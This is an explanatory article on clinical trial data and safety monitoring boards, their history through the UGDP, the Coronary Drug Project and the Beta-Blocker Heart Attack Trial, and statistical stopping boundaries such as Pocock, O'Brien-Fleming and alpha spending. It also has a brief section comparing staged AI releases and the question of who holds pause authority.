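# Data and safety monitoring boards and stopping rules as a model for AI oversight

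## How a clinical trial is watched while it runs

A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) is a small group of independent experts who review the accumulating results of a clinical trial while it is running and advise whether it should continue. Many companies and regulators call it a data monitoring committee (DMC); "monitoring board" here refers to both. Its members see how patients on the new treatment are faring compared with patients on the alternative, which almost nobody else connected with the trial sees before it ends. They report to the sponsor, which is the company or public agency that initiates the trial and takes responsibility for it. The sponsor normally makes the final decision.

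Some trials had data monitoring committees by the early 1960s. In 1967, outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first proposed making them a formal part of trial organisation, in the Greenberg Report. Early committees mostly monitored large, publicly funded trials of treatments meant to prevent death or serious illness. Industry has used them more widely since the 1990s, according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance for sponsors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

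### Basic terms

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new heart drug prevents deaths. They recruit 2,000 patients, and a computer randomly assigns each one to the drug or to a placebo, a dummy pill. This randomisation makes the two groups, or arms, alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a difference in deaths too large to be luck must come from the drug. Blinding means hiding the assignment, here by making the two pills look and taste the same, because a doctor who knew that a patient was on placebo might prescribe extra treatment or judge a doubtful symptom differently.

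After a year, 100 of the 1,000 placebo patients have died and 75 of the 1,000 drug patients. The test statistic z is the difference in death rates between the two arms divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. Here the difference is 2.5 percentage points and the standard error is about 1.26, so z is about 1.98. If the drug did nothing, z would be further than 1.96 from zero, in either direction, in only 5% of such trials, and by convention researchers call a result beyond that point statistically significant. Concluding that a treatment has an effect when it has none is a type I error, and alpha is the probability of that error that the researchers allow, in this case 5%.

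Power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if the treatment really has an effect of a stated size. If a drug lowers the risk of death from 10% to 7.5%, a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm has about an even chance of getting a significant result. With 2,000 in each arm, the power rises to about 80%.

Trials that follow patients for years record when people die as well as how many. They usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of deaths (or other events) in one arm divided by the rate in the other. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that, at any moment, patients still alive on the drug are dying at three quarters of the rate of those still alive on placebo. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and one above 1 means the drug arm is doing worse.

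All of this assumes that the researchers test the data once, at the end. An interim analysis, a comparison of the arms before the trial is complete, makes it more likely that z will pass 1.96 by chance at some point. Statisticians compensate with stopping boundaries, which are stricter thresholds fixed in advance. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to an international checklist for trial protocols, reprints a protocol with a single interim analysis at the halfway point, after 500 participants. Stopping the trial there requires a result that chance would produce less than 0.54% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

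### Patients now and patients later

As results accumulate, the interests of two groups of patients can conflict. Once one arm looks better, people in the trial or about to join it benefit from stopping early, because many of them are on the other arm or would be assigned to it. People who fall ill later need the trial to reach the right answer, and to run long enough to measure the benefit well and reveal side effects that are rare or slow to appear. A longer trial serves them better until it only delays a treatment that works.

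Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an extreme example in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012). A trial that finished with 200 deaths on one arm and five on the other would draw severe criticism, because the difference would have been plain much earlier and many of the 200 need not have died. In the early days of trials, investigators often made the opposite mistake of stopping too soon. They looked at the data routinely and ended the trial once the difference reached nominal significance, which produced false positive reports and results that few people trusted.

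The statistical methods of the 1970s and 1980s brought the second mistake under control, but they did not settle how much evidence is enough to stop a trial, a question Ellenberg calls inherently subjective. Critics of early stopping argue that a shortened trial exaggerates the benefit and fails to persuade practising doctors. Defenders reply that the exaggeration is small and correctable, and that a slightly better estimate does not justify withholding a proven life-saving treatment from people in the trial.

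FDA considers it usually right to stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than for benefit. But if a drug seems to save lives and also to cause strokes, a board may want to measure the stroke risk precisely before it acts. FDA therefore wants boards to see effectiveness data alongside safety data, even when their main job is to monitor safety.

Some harms can also be detected only by comparing the trial's arms. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, may be enough to implicate a drug, but one heart attack in a trial of elderly patients is not evidence against the drug, because some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. The evidence would have to be a higher rate of heart attacks in the drug arm than in the control arm.

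### From appointment to recommendation

The sponsor usually appoints the board, sometimes with the trial's steering committee. The board typically has three to seven members. Most are clinicians who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician. A trial with unusually high risks may add a medical ethicist. In its earlier 2006 guidance, FDA also suggested a member who has the disease or is a close relative of someone who does.

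Members should have no part in running the trial and no continuing financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee for serving. FDA also warns against appointing people known to have strong views on the treatment, which it regards as an intellectual conflict of interest. These conditions are hard to meet because the people who know most about a disease have generally worked with the companies that develop drugs for it, and too strict a test of independence would leave the board short of expertise. Members also run some legal risk. Ellenberg knew of lawsuits that had ended in confidential settlements, and she noted that companies often agree to cover members' liability. She saw a weakness in that arrangement because the company's lawyers would defend the member while owing their first duty to the company.

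The board and the sponsor agree on a written charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter covers the board's purpose, meeting schedule and quorum, who may attend each part of a meeting, what data the board will receive, the criteria for stopping the trial early, and the recommendations the board can make. They agree on these rules in advance because someone who had already seen the results could write rules to suit them. For the same reason, the FDA says that a board should not redesign a trial once it has seen results broken down by treatment arm.

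An independent statistician, who is outside the sponsor's trial team, prepares those results but has no vote on the board, which has its own statistician. Ellenberg gives the example of a trial designed to test whether a drug relieves heart failure. Midway through, another trial reports that a related drug prolongs life, and the sponsor considers making survival the main outcome instead. If the statistician advising on the change already knows that survival in the sponsor's own trial favours the drug, sceptics will ask whether that knowledge influenced the advice. Having a second statistician who alone handles the interim results removes this suspicion. However, an outsider may know the trial less well and so explain it less well to the board.

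Meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can join the board to discuss recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork, using data pooled across all patients. In the closed session, only the board and the independent statistician review the outcomes by arm. Some boards see the arms labelled only A and B, but FDA still treats such data as unblinded. Hróbjartsson and colleagues report that experts generally discourage blinding the board. A board that is meant to react sooner to harm than to benefit needs to know which arm is which.

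The board then makes its recommendation, and most often it is to carry on unchanged. The whole report to the sponsor may be one sentence to that effect. A board can also recommend:

- modifying the trial, for instance by lowering the dose, excluding a group of patients at special risk, dropping one arm, or warning participants of a new danger and asking for their consent again;
- suspending enrolment or treatment until it has resolved a particular doubt;
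- stopping the trial, because of harm, because of clear benefit, or because of futility, meaning that the trial is very unlikely to show the benefit it was designed to detect.

When the board recommends a change, it should give the sponsor only the data needed to decide, because the trial may continue and the sponsor should then still be blind. The board considers the statistical boundaries but does not have to follow them. For example, if a trial crosses its boundary for benefit just as an unexpected side effect appears, the board could reasonably ask for more data. Ellenberg would not let members do this simply because they doubt that the benefit is as large as it looks. She thinks they should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start.

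### Who advises and who decides

A monitoring board usually cannot stop a trial itself. FDA states that after a board's recommendation, the sponsor makes the final decision on ending the trial. Protocols also leave this decision to the sponsor. In a Kenyan trial of a malaria-preventing mosquito repellent, which Hróbjartsson and colleagues use as an example, the board may recommend stopping for safety, but the sponsor is responsible for stopping the trial. That protocol also gives the sponsor, the funder and the company SC Johnson access to the interim data. FDA generally advises restricting such data to the board and its statistician, so trials evidently do not all follow its guidance on confidentiality.

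Many large trials have a steering committee made up of investigators, other experts and usually some of the sponsor's staff. It oversees the conduct of the trial and may receive the board's recommendations on the sponsor's behalf, but it should not see outcomes broken down by treatment arm.

An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), approves the trial before it starts and keeps its approval under review. It generally doesn't see results broken down by treatment arm either. A trial run at many hospitals may have several ethics committees, each responsible for its own patients, but only one monitoring board. An ethics committee can suspend or withdraw its approval, and the research it oversees must then stop.

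The regulator is less closely involved. When a board makes a safety recommendation, the sponsor must investigate whether it points to a harm that the sponsor must report to FDA, and FDA may ask for the board's records after the trial. FDA can also impose a clinical hold, an order that halts a drug trial or prevents it from starting. The sponsor, the ethics committee and the regulator can therefore stop a trial, while the board, which has the fullest view of the evidence, can only advise. This arrangement works only if the sponsor heeds the board's advice, or if someone with power over the sponsor learns what the board has said. Several boards and sponsors have clashed over this.

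### Which trials have boards

Most clinical trials have no data and safety monitoring board. FDA strongly recommends one where participants risk death or serious illness, and sees further reason for one where patients are especially vulnerable or doctors have little experience with the type of treatment. A short trial may end before a board could usefully meet. US drug regulations require a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, such as people brought in unconscious. Public funders require boards more widely. NIH, the main US government funder of medical research, requires one for trials at several sites that carry potential risk to participants, according to the monitoring policy of NINR, its nursing research institute.

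The available figures on how common boards are are old. In a review cited by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 29% of protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003 reported using a board. Among trials entered in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov from 2007 to 2010, the share was about 40%. The two samples differ too much for this increase to establish a trend, though the FDA also believes that use has grown. The only figure for 2016 is less informative, because the 58% of protocols in two samples that mentioned whether the trial would have a board include those that said it would not. One third of the 2000–2003 protocols included interim analyses, about the same share as used boards. Interim analyses were far more common in cancer trials, where 71% of a set of Italian protocols from 2000 to 2005 included them.

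### The state of the guidance

FDA's 2006 guidance is still in effect. The agency published a draft replacement in February 2024, but as of July 2026 its website still listed the document as a draft and not in effect. Neither version is binding, and "should" in both means a recommendation. According to a comparison by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft is stricter mainly about financial ties. The 2006 version advised that board members "generally" have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor. The draft drops "generally" and extends the advice to relationships with the sponsor's direct competitors.

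NIH is also updating its basic monitoring policy, which dates from 1998, because study designs and monitoring practices have changed since then (NIH, 2026). The agency scheduled a public webinar for May 2026, and Jorgenson (2026), in *NIH Releases Draft Resources and Launches Policy Engagement Efforts*, invited comments until a draft policy appears.

### Staged release of AI systems

Companies that build AI systems also often use staged deployment, releasing a system first to their own staff, then to selected customers, then to the public. Each stage sometimes brings wider permissions, such as allowing the system to act on a user's computer unsupervised. The closest equivalent in medicine is the pause that FDA suggests for short, risky trials, in which nobody receives the next higher dose until independent reviewers have examined what happened at the last one. But a staged release often has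 no randomised control arm, which makes it hard to attribute a harm to the system when that harm also occurs without it. The developer also normally sees the evidence first, whereas the sponsor of a blinded trial is not supposed to see it at all. Both differences make it more important to know who holds pause authority, the recognised power to halt a release rather than just advise a halt. Unless a law or a contract gives that power to someone else, it stays with the company that built the system and stands to profit from the next stage.

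## The Coronary Drug Project and the first outside boards

In many early randomised trials, the doctors who treated the patients also watched the results and decided when to stop. The University Group Diabetes Program (UGDP), an American trial funded by NIH, worked this way. Its steering committee consisted of the directors and deputy directors of its twelve clinics and of the coordinating centre, which collected and analysed the data. The whole committee looked at the results for each treatment twice a year.

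### The tolbutamide vote

The trial enrolled its first patient in February 1961 and eventually randomised 1,027 people with adult-onset diabetes, now called type 2. They received a placebo, one of two insulin regimens, or one of two pills, tolbutamide or phenformin. Tolbutamide, the leading treatment of the time, lowered blood sugar, and doctors assumed that it therefore reduced illness and death. But patients taking it died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of those on diet alone. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 0.5% of the time. Deaths from all causes did not differ significantly.

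Curtis Meinert, deputy director of the coordinating centre, describes what followed in *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*. The trend began to worry the investigators in 1968, and in June 1969 the steering committee voted 13 to 12 to stop giving tolbutamide. The members then argued over who had been entitled to vote. Their rules did not clearly cover proxies or stand-ins, because everyone had expected to decide by consensus.

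The investigators meant to publish before they spoke in public, but they agreed to present the findings at a conference in June 1970, five months before the journal article came out. A financial news wire carried the story before the conference, so patients telephoned their doctors about a study the doctors could not yet read. A group of prominent diabetes specialists organised against the findings. They fought the warning that the FDA wanted on the drug's label, which took thirteen years to appear. They also sued for the trial's raw data, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1980.

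Some of the criticism had substance. James Moss, whom Robert Tattersall quotes in an account of the trial, pointed out in 1975 that the controversy rested on 30 deaths in the tolbutamide group against 20 in each of the others. Reclassifying the cause of three deaths in each group would have removed the statistical significance. *The Achilles heel of the University Group Diabetes Program* (Kilo, Miller and Williamson, 1980) argued that the placebo group's cardiovascular death rate was misleadingly low. However, FDA auditors who checked the death records in 1977 found no major discrepancies with the causes the investigators had assigned. A larger British trial reported in 1998 that three related drugs did not harm the heart, but it did not test tolbutamide.

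Most of these arguments concerned the quality of the data, and an outside board would not have prevented them. A board might have helped with two others. Critics said that the investigators had no basis for acting on deaths, since the protocol had not listed mortality as an outcome. Thomas Chalmers, who directed NIH's research hospital at the time of the vote, objected that investigators who judge whether their own trial should continue have a conflict of interest.

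### The Greenberg Report

By the time of the tolbutamide vote, another part of NIH had begun to bring in outsiders. The National Heart Institute was unsure how to oversee the Coronary Drug Project, a heart trial with 53 clinics, and asked the Heart Special Project Committee, led by Bernard Greenberg, for advice. The committee's *Organization, Review, and Administration of Cooperative Studies* (1967), usually called the Greenberg Report, circulated for two decades before the journal *Controlled Clinical Trials* printed it in 1988.

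DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006), in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, a collection of accounts by people involved in monitoring, quote the main recommendations of Greenberg's committee. The committee considered it "almost essential" to have a board of senior scientists who knew the field but contributed no data to the trial. It also wanted every such trial to have a way to end early, because the data might answer the question sooner than expected, the trial might turn out to be unable to achieve its aims, or advances elsewhere might make it unnecessary. The committee said that if the Institute itself had to end a trial, it should do so only on the recommendation of outside consultants.

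Chalmers explained the danger of leaving the task to investigators in a letter to the chairman of the Coronary Drug Project's Policy Board in October 1967. The project's investigators were all then still seeing deaths and side effects by treatment group, labelled A to F, at their twice-yearly meetings. Chalmers feared that doctors who saw one drug doing slightly better would want it for their own patients, and would leave the trial or break the blinding over a difference that might be due to chance. He also feared that doctors who knew which problems to expect would diagnose them too readily, which would bias later data.

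The project stopped showing its investigators these results in 1968 and set up a data monitoring committee, later renamed the Data and Safety Monitoring Committee. This committee was not independent by modern standards. Its 13 to 16 members included the chairman of the trial's steering committee, staff of the coordinating centre and laboratories, and officials of the Institute that funded the trial, but no doctors from the clinics. The committee sent its recommendations to the Policy Board, whose five voting members had no other part in the project. The Policy Board could confirm or overturn the recommendations before they reached the Institute, but it formally reviewed the data only when the committee proposed a change.

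### Three treatments stopped early

The Coronary Drug Project tested whether drugs that alter blood fats would prolong the lives of men who had survived a heart attack. Between March 1966 and October 1969 it recruited 8,341 men aged 30 to 64. About 1,100 went into each of five drug groups: oestrogen at 2.5 mg a day, oestrogen at 5 mg a day, dextrothyroxine (a form of thyroid hormone), clofibrate and nicotinic acid. Another 2,789 received a placebo. The placebo group was larger because it served as the comparison for all five drug groups. The main outcome was death from any cause.

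The higher dose of oestrogen was the first treatment to be stopped, in May 1970. Of the men taking it, 8.1% had died, against 6.9% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (z = 1.33). But 6.2% had suffered a non-fatal heart attack, against 3.2% on placebo (z = 4.11). The committee had to consider whether the second difference was real. Oestrogen had feminising side effects, so many doctors could tell who was taking it and might have been quicker to diagnose a heart attack in those men. If so, the men on oestrogen should have had more frequent but shorter hospital stays, fewer later deaths among those diagnosed, and weaker signs of damage on heart tracings, which specialists read without knowing the treatment. The analysts found none of these patterns.

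The committee then split the men by risk. Among the higher-risk men, who had had several heart attacks or one with complications, 13.9% had died on oestrogen and 8.5% on placebo, and the committee voted 10 to 1 to stop the drug for them. Among the lower-risk men, slightly fewer had died on oestrogen than on placebo, and the committee voted 7 to 5 against stopping it. The next day the Policy Board, made up of outsiders, overruled the committee, which included insiders, and stopped the drug for the lower-risk men too, partly because the excess of non-fatal heart attacks was concentrated among them.

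By August 1971 about 15% of the men taking dextrothyroxine had died, against 12.5% on placebo, a difference just short of significance (z = 1.88). The analysts searched 48 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial to see which men the drug was harming. Because a search that wide will usually turn up some striking pattern by chance, they also simulated trials in which deaths occurred at random. They found that the patterns for heart rate and for a history of angina (chest pain) were stronger than chance would normally produce.

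They also used heart rate, angina and previous heart attacks to divide the men into a high-risk and a low-risk group, choosing the definitions that made the drug's effects look most different between the two. Since they had fitted these groups to the existing deaths, they could test them only on new deaths. Over the next ten months, 5.4% of the high-risk men on dextrothyroxine died, compared with 3.8% on placebo, so the harm persisted. In the low-risk group, the drug had earlier seemed to save lives, with 4.1% dead compared with 7.7% on placebo, but over the ten months the death rates were nearly equal, at 2.5% and 2.4%. The committee voted unanimously to stop the drug in the high-risk men and by 7 to 6 to stop it in the rest, and the Policy Board agreed.

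By early 1973 the lower dose of oestrogen had not clearly caused harm. Of the 1,101 men assigned to it, 219 had died, or 19.9%, compared with 18.8% on placebo. They had also had more blood clots in the veins and possibly more cancer deaths. The analysts asked whether the drug could still show a benefit by the planned end of the trial in 1974. They expected 670 deaths on placebo by then, so a significant difference in favour of oestrogen would require no more than 232 deaths in its group. That allowed only 13 more deaths among its 882 survivors, or 1.5%, compared with an expected 6.4% of the placebo survivors. The committee considered this extremely unlikely and stopped the treatment in March because a worthwhile benefit was out of reach. As Paul Canner explains in his chapter for DeMets and colleagues, the project was not trying to prove beyond doubt that a drug was harmful, which would have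 been unethical.

### Clofibrate and the trouble with repeated looks

The committee let the clofibrate arm run to the end, although stopping early could have made the drug a celebrated treatment. The coordinating centre recalculated the difference in deaths every two months. Three times in the first 30 months, z passed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, in clofibrate's favour. The advantage later disappeared, and by the end 25.5% of the men on clofibrate had died, compared with 25.4% of those on placebo. The project's researchers published the full sequence of results in 1981, in a paper on the practical aspects of decision making in trials, and the case became a standard warning against acting on the first significant result.

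Such results are common because repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing, and statisticians test it at the 5% level each time another equal batch of data arrives. The chance of a false positive is 5% at the first look. Some trials that were not significant then will be significant at the second look, so the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 8%. It reaches about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. It rises by less than 5 percentage points per look because each test includes all the earlier data, so a trial far from significance at one look will probably not be significant at the next.

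Many of these false positives would disappear if the trial continued, as clofibrate's did, but an investigator who stops at the first one never finds out. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe analysed the problem in 1969 in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*, and the project's statisticians drew on their work. In 1974 McPherson gave doctors a simple table of stricter thresholds to use when they planned to look at the data more than once, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

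The Coronary Drug Project had a higher risk of a false positive than this example because it tested five drugs at every look. Canner puts the overall risk at perhaps 30 or 35%. The committee used several statistical methods to allow for this, all of which required a much larger z early in the trial, but none of them determined its decisions.

The committee also declined to check whether clofibrate had worked in the men who took it faithfully. Later figures showed that this comparison could have been mistaken for strong evidence that the drug worked, because men who took at least 80% of their capsules were less likely to die within five years on either clofibrate or placebo. On clofibrate, 15.0% of these men died, against 24.6% of those who took fewer capsules. On placebo, the figures were 15.1% and 28.2%. The men who took their capsules regularly evidently differed in other ways that affected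 their survival, and adjusting for 40 known characteristics removed only part of the gap.

### How boards spread

After the Greenberg Report, essentially all the cooperative trials that the National Heart Institute funded had a separate committee to review outcomes. Other NIH institutes, drug companies and researchers abroad took up the idea over the following decades. Boards also became more independent, and by 1988 the Institute, renamed the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), was using boards that included none of a trial's investigators, as Goodman (1988) records in *Medical Technology Assessment Directory*. Meinert traces NIH's 1998 policy, which made boards compulsory for many multi-site trials, to Chalmers's objection to the way the UGDP had monitored itself.

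Boards that were independent of the investigators were not always independent of the sponsor. Ellenberg writes that industry trials came to exclude company staff from meetings that discussed results by arm, but that most US government sponsors still let their own staff attend. According to a 2009 description she cites, NHLBI responded to an unwelcome recommendation by working with the board on a revised one that the institute would accept. Many board members also depended on NIH for their research grants, which made it harder for them to insist on their original recommendation. By 2011, NHLBI had begun to restrict its staff's involvement and was allowing boards to meet without them.

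As demand for boards has grown, members have also become harder to find. DeMets (2013), in *Data monitoring committees*, reported a serious shortage of people with experience monitoring trials, and complained that board charters were turning into long legal documents that members were expected to follow to the letter.

Meinert regards the strict separation of boards from investigators as an unfortunate legacy of the UGDP, because the people who collect the data know its pitfalls better than any outsider. In the UGDP, his own trial, the protocol required clinics to measure sugar in whole blood. About three years after enrolment began, a chance remark at an investigators' meeting revealed that four of the twelve clinics were using serum, the fluid left after blood clots, which gives higher readings. The mistake affected 280 patients, and after correction 57 of them fell below the threshold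 for entering the trial. A board reading only summary tables could easily have missed this. Investigators can now raise such problems in a board's open session.

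## How stopping boundaries are set, from the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

The committee of the Coronary Drug Project used several statistical methods at once, but none determined its decisions. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which the same institute began in 1978, was one of the first large trials whose board chose a single formal stopping boundary near the start and compared every interim result with it. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*, by Friedman, DeMets and Hardy, describes how the board chose the boundary and what it did when the results crossed it.

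### Propranolol after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart by blocking the effects of adrenaline. Several trials in the 1970s tested them in people who had survived a heart attack, but the long-term trials were mostly inconclusive. Some were too small, one used a drug that turned out to be toxic, and others may have used too low a dose. A workshop at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) therefore recommended a larger trial of propranolol, a beta-blocker whose side effects doctors already knew well.

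The trial enrolled patients aged 30 to 69 who had had a heart attack between 5 and 21 days earlier, and its main outcome was death from any cause. The designers expected 18% of the placebo patients to die within three years and hoped propranolol would cut that figure by 28%. They also expected about a quarter of the propranolol patients to stop taking the drug and about a fifth of the placebo patients to start taking a beta-blocker, which would shrink the measured reduction to about 21%. They wanted 4,020 patients, to give the trial 90% power to detect a reduction of that size. They enrolled 3,837, which lowered the power to 89%.

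An independent Policy and Data Monitoring Board advised the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). The board planned to review the results seven times, about every six months, from May 1979 to the trial's scheduled end in June 1982.

### How a boundary keeps the error at 5%

Seven tests at the usual threshold of 1.96 would have produced far too many false positives, as the Coronary Drug Project's statisticians knew. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, proposed a way to test the results repeatedly without this problem. He considered it unethical to fix the number of patients in advance and ignore the results until the end, but designs that allowed a test after every few patients were often impracticable. In his group sequential design, patients enter in equal groups, and after each group statisticians test all the data gathered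 so far.

Suppose there are five equal groups, and each one, analysed alone, gives its own z. If the treatment does nothing, these five values are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To get z for all the data after k groups, statisticians add the first k values and divide by √k. Because the values are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √k, and dividing by √k brings that back to 1.

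Each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so the values of z are correlated. The correlation between look i and a later look j is √(i/j), which is 0.71 for the first and second looks and 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. In a large trial, these correlations and the bell curve give the joint distribution of z, meaning the probability of every possible sequence of results. A computer can then calculate the probability that a useless treatment would cross at least one of a proposed set of thresholds, and adjust the thresholds until that probability is 5%.

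With two looks at the data, raising the z-score threshold at both from 1.96 to 2.18 lowers the chance of a false positive from 8.3% to 5% (Proschan, Lan and Wittes, *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, 2006).

Other pairs of thresholds also give 5%, because a stricter threshold at the first look allows a more lenient one at the second. The designers choose a pair based on how easy they want it to be to stop early and how strict a final threshold they will accept in exchange.

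### Three boundaries compared

This table shows how far z must be from zero, in either direction, at each of five equally spaced looks. The total error is 5% for the first two boundaries and slightly more for the third.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
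| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look. This makes early stopping fairly easy, but a trial that runs to its planned end must still reach a z of 2.41. A final z of 2.2 would therefore not be significant, although it would have been if nobody had looked earlier. Designers must also plan for 21 to 23% more patients to keep the same power as a trial with no interim looks. The threshold rises without limit as they add looks, so continuous monitoring needs another kind of method, such as anytime-valid tests. According to Proschan and colleagues, Pocock later cautioned against using his boundary.

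Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published their stopping boundary in 1979. It is easiest to understand as a limit on a running total, which is z multiplied by the square root of the share of the data gathered so far. With five looks, the boundary is 2.04 at every look. If a treatment brings the total exactly to the boundary and then has no further effect, the total still has an even chance of finishing above 2.04. The boundary corresponds to a z of 2.04/√0.2, or 4.56, after one fifth of the data and 2.04/√0.4, or 3.23, after two fifths, so early stopping is very hard. According to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, an online textbook chapter, the first look requires a result that chance would produce about five times in a million. In return, the final threshold is close to 1.96, and the trial needs only about 3% more patients than one with only a final analysis.

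The Haybittle-Peto boundary is the simplest. John Haybittle suggested in 1971 that trials require a z of 3 at every interim look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. Many later versions instead require a result that chance would produce less than 0.1% of the time, which corresponds to a z of 3.29. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives 3.5 as the figure Richard Peto and colleagues suggested. The trial needs no extra patients, but the total chance of a false positive slightly exceeds 5%. Designers can correct this by tightening the final test, for example from 5% to 4.6% when there are four interim looks at 0.1%.

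The sudden drop in the boundary at the last look can give odd results. Proschan and colleagues imagine a trial in which z is 2.8 at the fourth of five looks, too low to stop. The last fifth of the patients then do worse on the new treatment than on the old, with a z of −1 for that group alone. The overall z falls to 2.06, yet the result is now significant, even though the new evidence counted against the treatment. This cannot happen with the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, because bad results lower the running total while the level it must reach stays the same.

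The choice between caution and speed also affects the patients already in the trial. Suppose a trial would have 85% power with a single test at the end, and its designers add one look at the halfway point. If the treatment works as well as they assumed, the trial will stop at that look 48% of the time under Pocock's boundary and about 25% of the time under O'Brien and Fleming's. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary therefore keeps more patients on the worse treatment for longer. But Pocock's reduces overall power to 81%, while O'Brien and Fleming's leaves it almost unchanged. According to the James Lind Library, statisticians argued about this trade-off through the 1980s and 1990s, and most came to prefer conservative boundaries only at the end of that period.

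### The decision in October 1981

The board monitoring the propranolol trial considered Pocock's and Peto's boundaries before choosing O'Brien and Fleming's, which its statisticians had in an unpublished copy. The final threshold was close to 1.96, the usual cutoff for statistical significance, so the trial would not need more patients and doctors would find the result easier to understand. The board also wanted to be cautious about stopping early, when there would be few deaths and the first patients might not resemble those who enrolled later.

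With seven equally spaced looks, the O'Brien-Fleming running total must reach 2.063, which gives the thresholds in the last column of the table below. The table's other figures come from *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), a software manual that uses the trial as an example. In this example, z comes from the logrank test, which compares both the number and the timing of deaths in the two arms.

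| Meeting | Deaths so far | z | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1979 | 56 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
| October 1979 | 77 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| March 1980 | 126 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| October 1980 | 177 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| April 1981 | 247 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| October 1981 | 318 | 2.82 | 2.23 |

From the second meeting on, z stayed above 1.96. An investigator following the habits of the 1960s could have declared propranolol a success in October 1979, after 77 deaths. That would have been correct, but clofibrate had looked just as promising in the Coronary Drug Project and turned out not to work.

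At its fifth meeting, the board recommended continuing the trial, even though the propranolol result was only slightly short of its stopping boundary. A Norwegian trial had also just reported that timolol, a similar drug, cut deaths among 1,884 heart attack survivors from 16.2% to 10.4%. But other beta-blocker trials had given conflicting results, and nobody yet knew the long-term effects of propranolol. The board also had ethical grounds for waiting, because every patient was by then at least six months past the heart attack that had brought them into the trial, and no evidence showed that starting a beta-blocker so late did any good. The board asked only that the investigators be told about the timolol result.

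By October 1981 the result had crossed the boundary easily, but the board still debated whether to stop. It calculated conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far, and found that the conclusion would very probably stand even if propranolol had no further effect. It also used a checklist that one of its members had written to check, among other things, whether the two arms had been alike at the start, whether staff had recorded deaths equally well in both, and whether the benefit was consistent across subgroups. None of these checks gave it reason to doubt the result.

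The members also asked what they would learn from another nine months. The estimates for the first two years of treatment were nearly complete and would barely change. For the third year, the standard error of the death rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.68 percentage points on propranolol and from 1.30 to 0.82 on placebo. Friedman and colleagues call this gain modest, although the placebo standard error would have fallen by more than a third. Very few patients had reached four years, so stopping would leave the longer-term benefit uncertain even though doctors would presumably prescribe the drug indefinitely. Some doctors might also find a shortened trial less convincing, though the timolol result reduced that worry.

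One argument for stopping came from the consent form, which had told patients that if propranolol proved beneficial, "the study will be stopped as soon as this is known". Some regarded this as a contract with the patients that took effect once the result crossed the boundary. A second argument was that patients on placebo might have another heart attack, and they and their doctors would then need to know what the trial had found.

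The board voted narrowly to recommend stopping, and NHLBI accepted the recommendation. After an average of 25 months, 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. The relative reduction of about 26% was somewhat larger than the designers had allowed for, though far fewer placebo patients had died than they expected.

Pocock's threshold for seven looks is 2.485, so a z of 2.82 would have stopped the trial at the same meeting. That z was not high enough to stop the trial under Haybittle's rule, so it would have continued to its planned end unless the board overrode the rule.

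### Spending the allowed error

After the trial, critics pointed out that it had not exactly met O'Brien and Fleming's assumption of equal amounts of new information between looks. The board met by the calendar, and after the first meeting the number of new deaths per interval ranged from 21 to 71. Simulations suggested that this made little difference to the error rate. An extra meeting between the fifth and sixth, or a month after the sixth, would have been a harder problem, because the thresholds were calculated for seven looks and the board would have needed new ones. Slow recruitment can cause the same problem by making a trial run longer and adding looks.

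Two statisticians, Gordon Lan and David DeMets, solved this problem in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (1983) by deciding in advance how fast to use up the allowed error instead of when to look. They expressed this rule as a mathematical function, which later works call a spending function, and the approach became known as alpha spending. The function depends on the information fraction, written t, which is the share of the trial's planned information gathered so far. In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths to date divided by the number expected by the end. The function starts at zero and reaches the full alpha when t is 1.

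At each look, the statistician calculates t, reads off the total error allowed by that point and subtracts what earlier looks have already used, which leaves the error available for this look. The statistician then finds the threshold that a useless treatment would have exactly that probability of crossing for the first time at this look. The calculation uses only the current and earlier looks, so nobody has to know when the next look will come or how many there will be.

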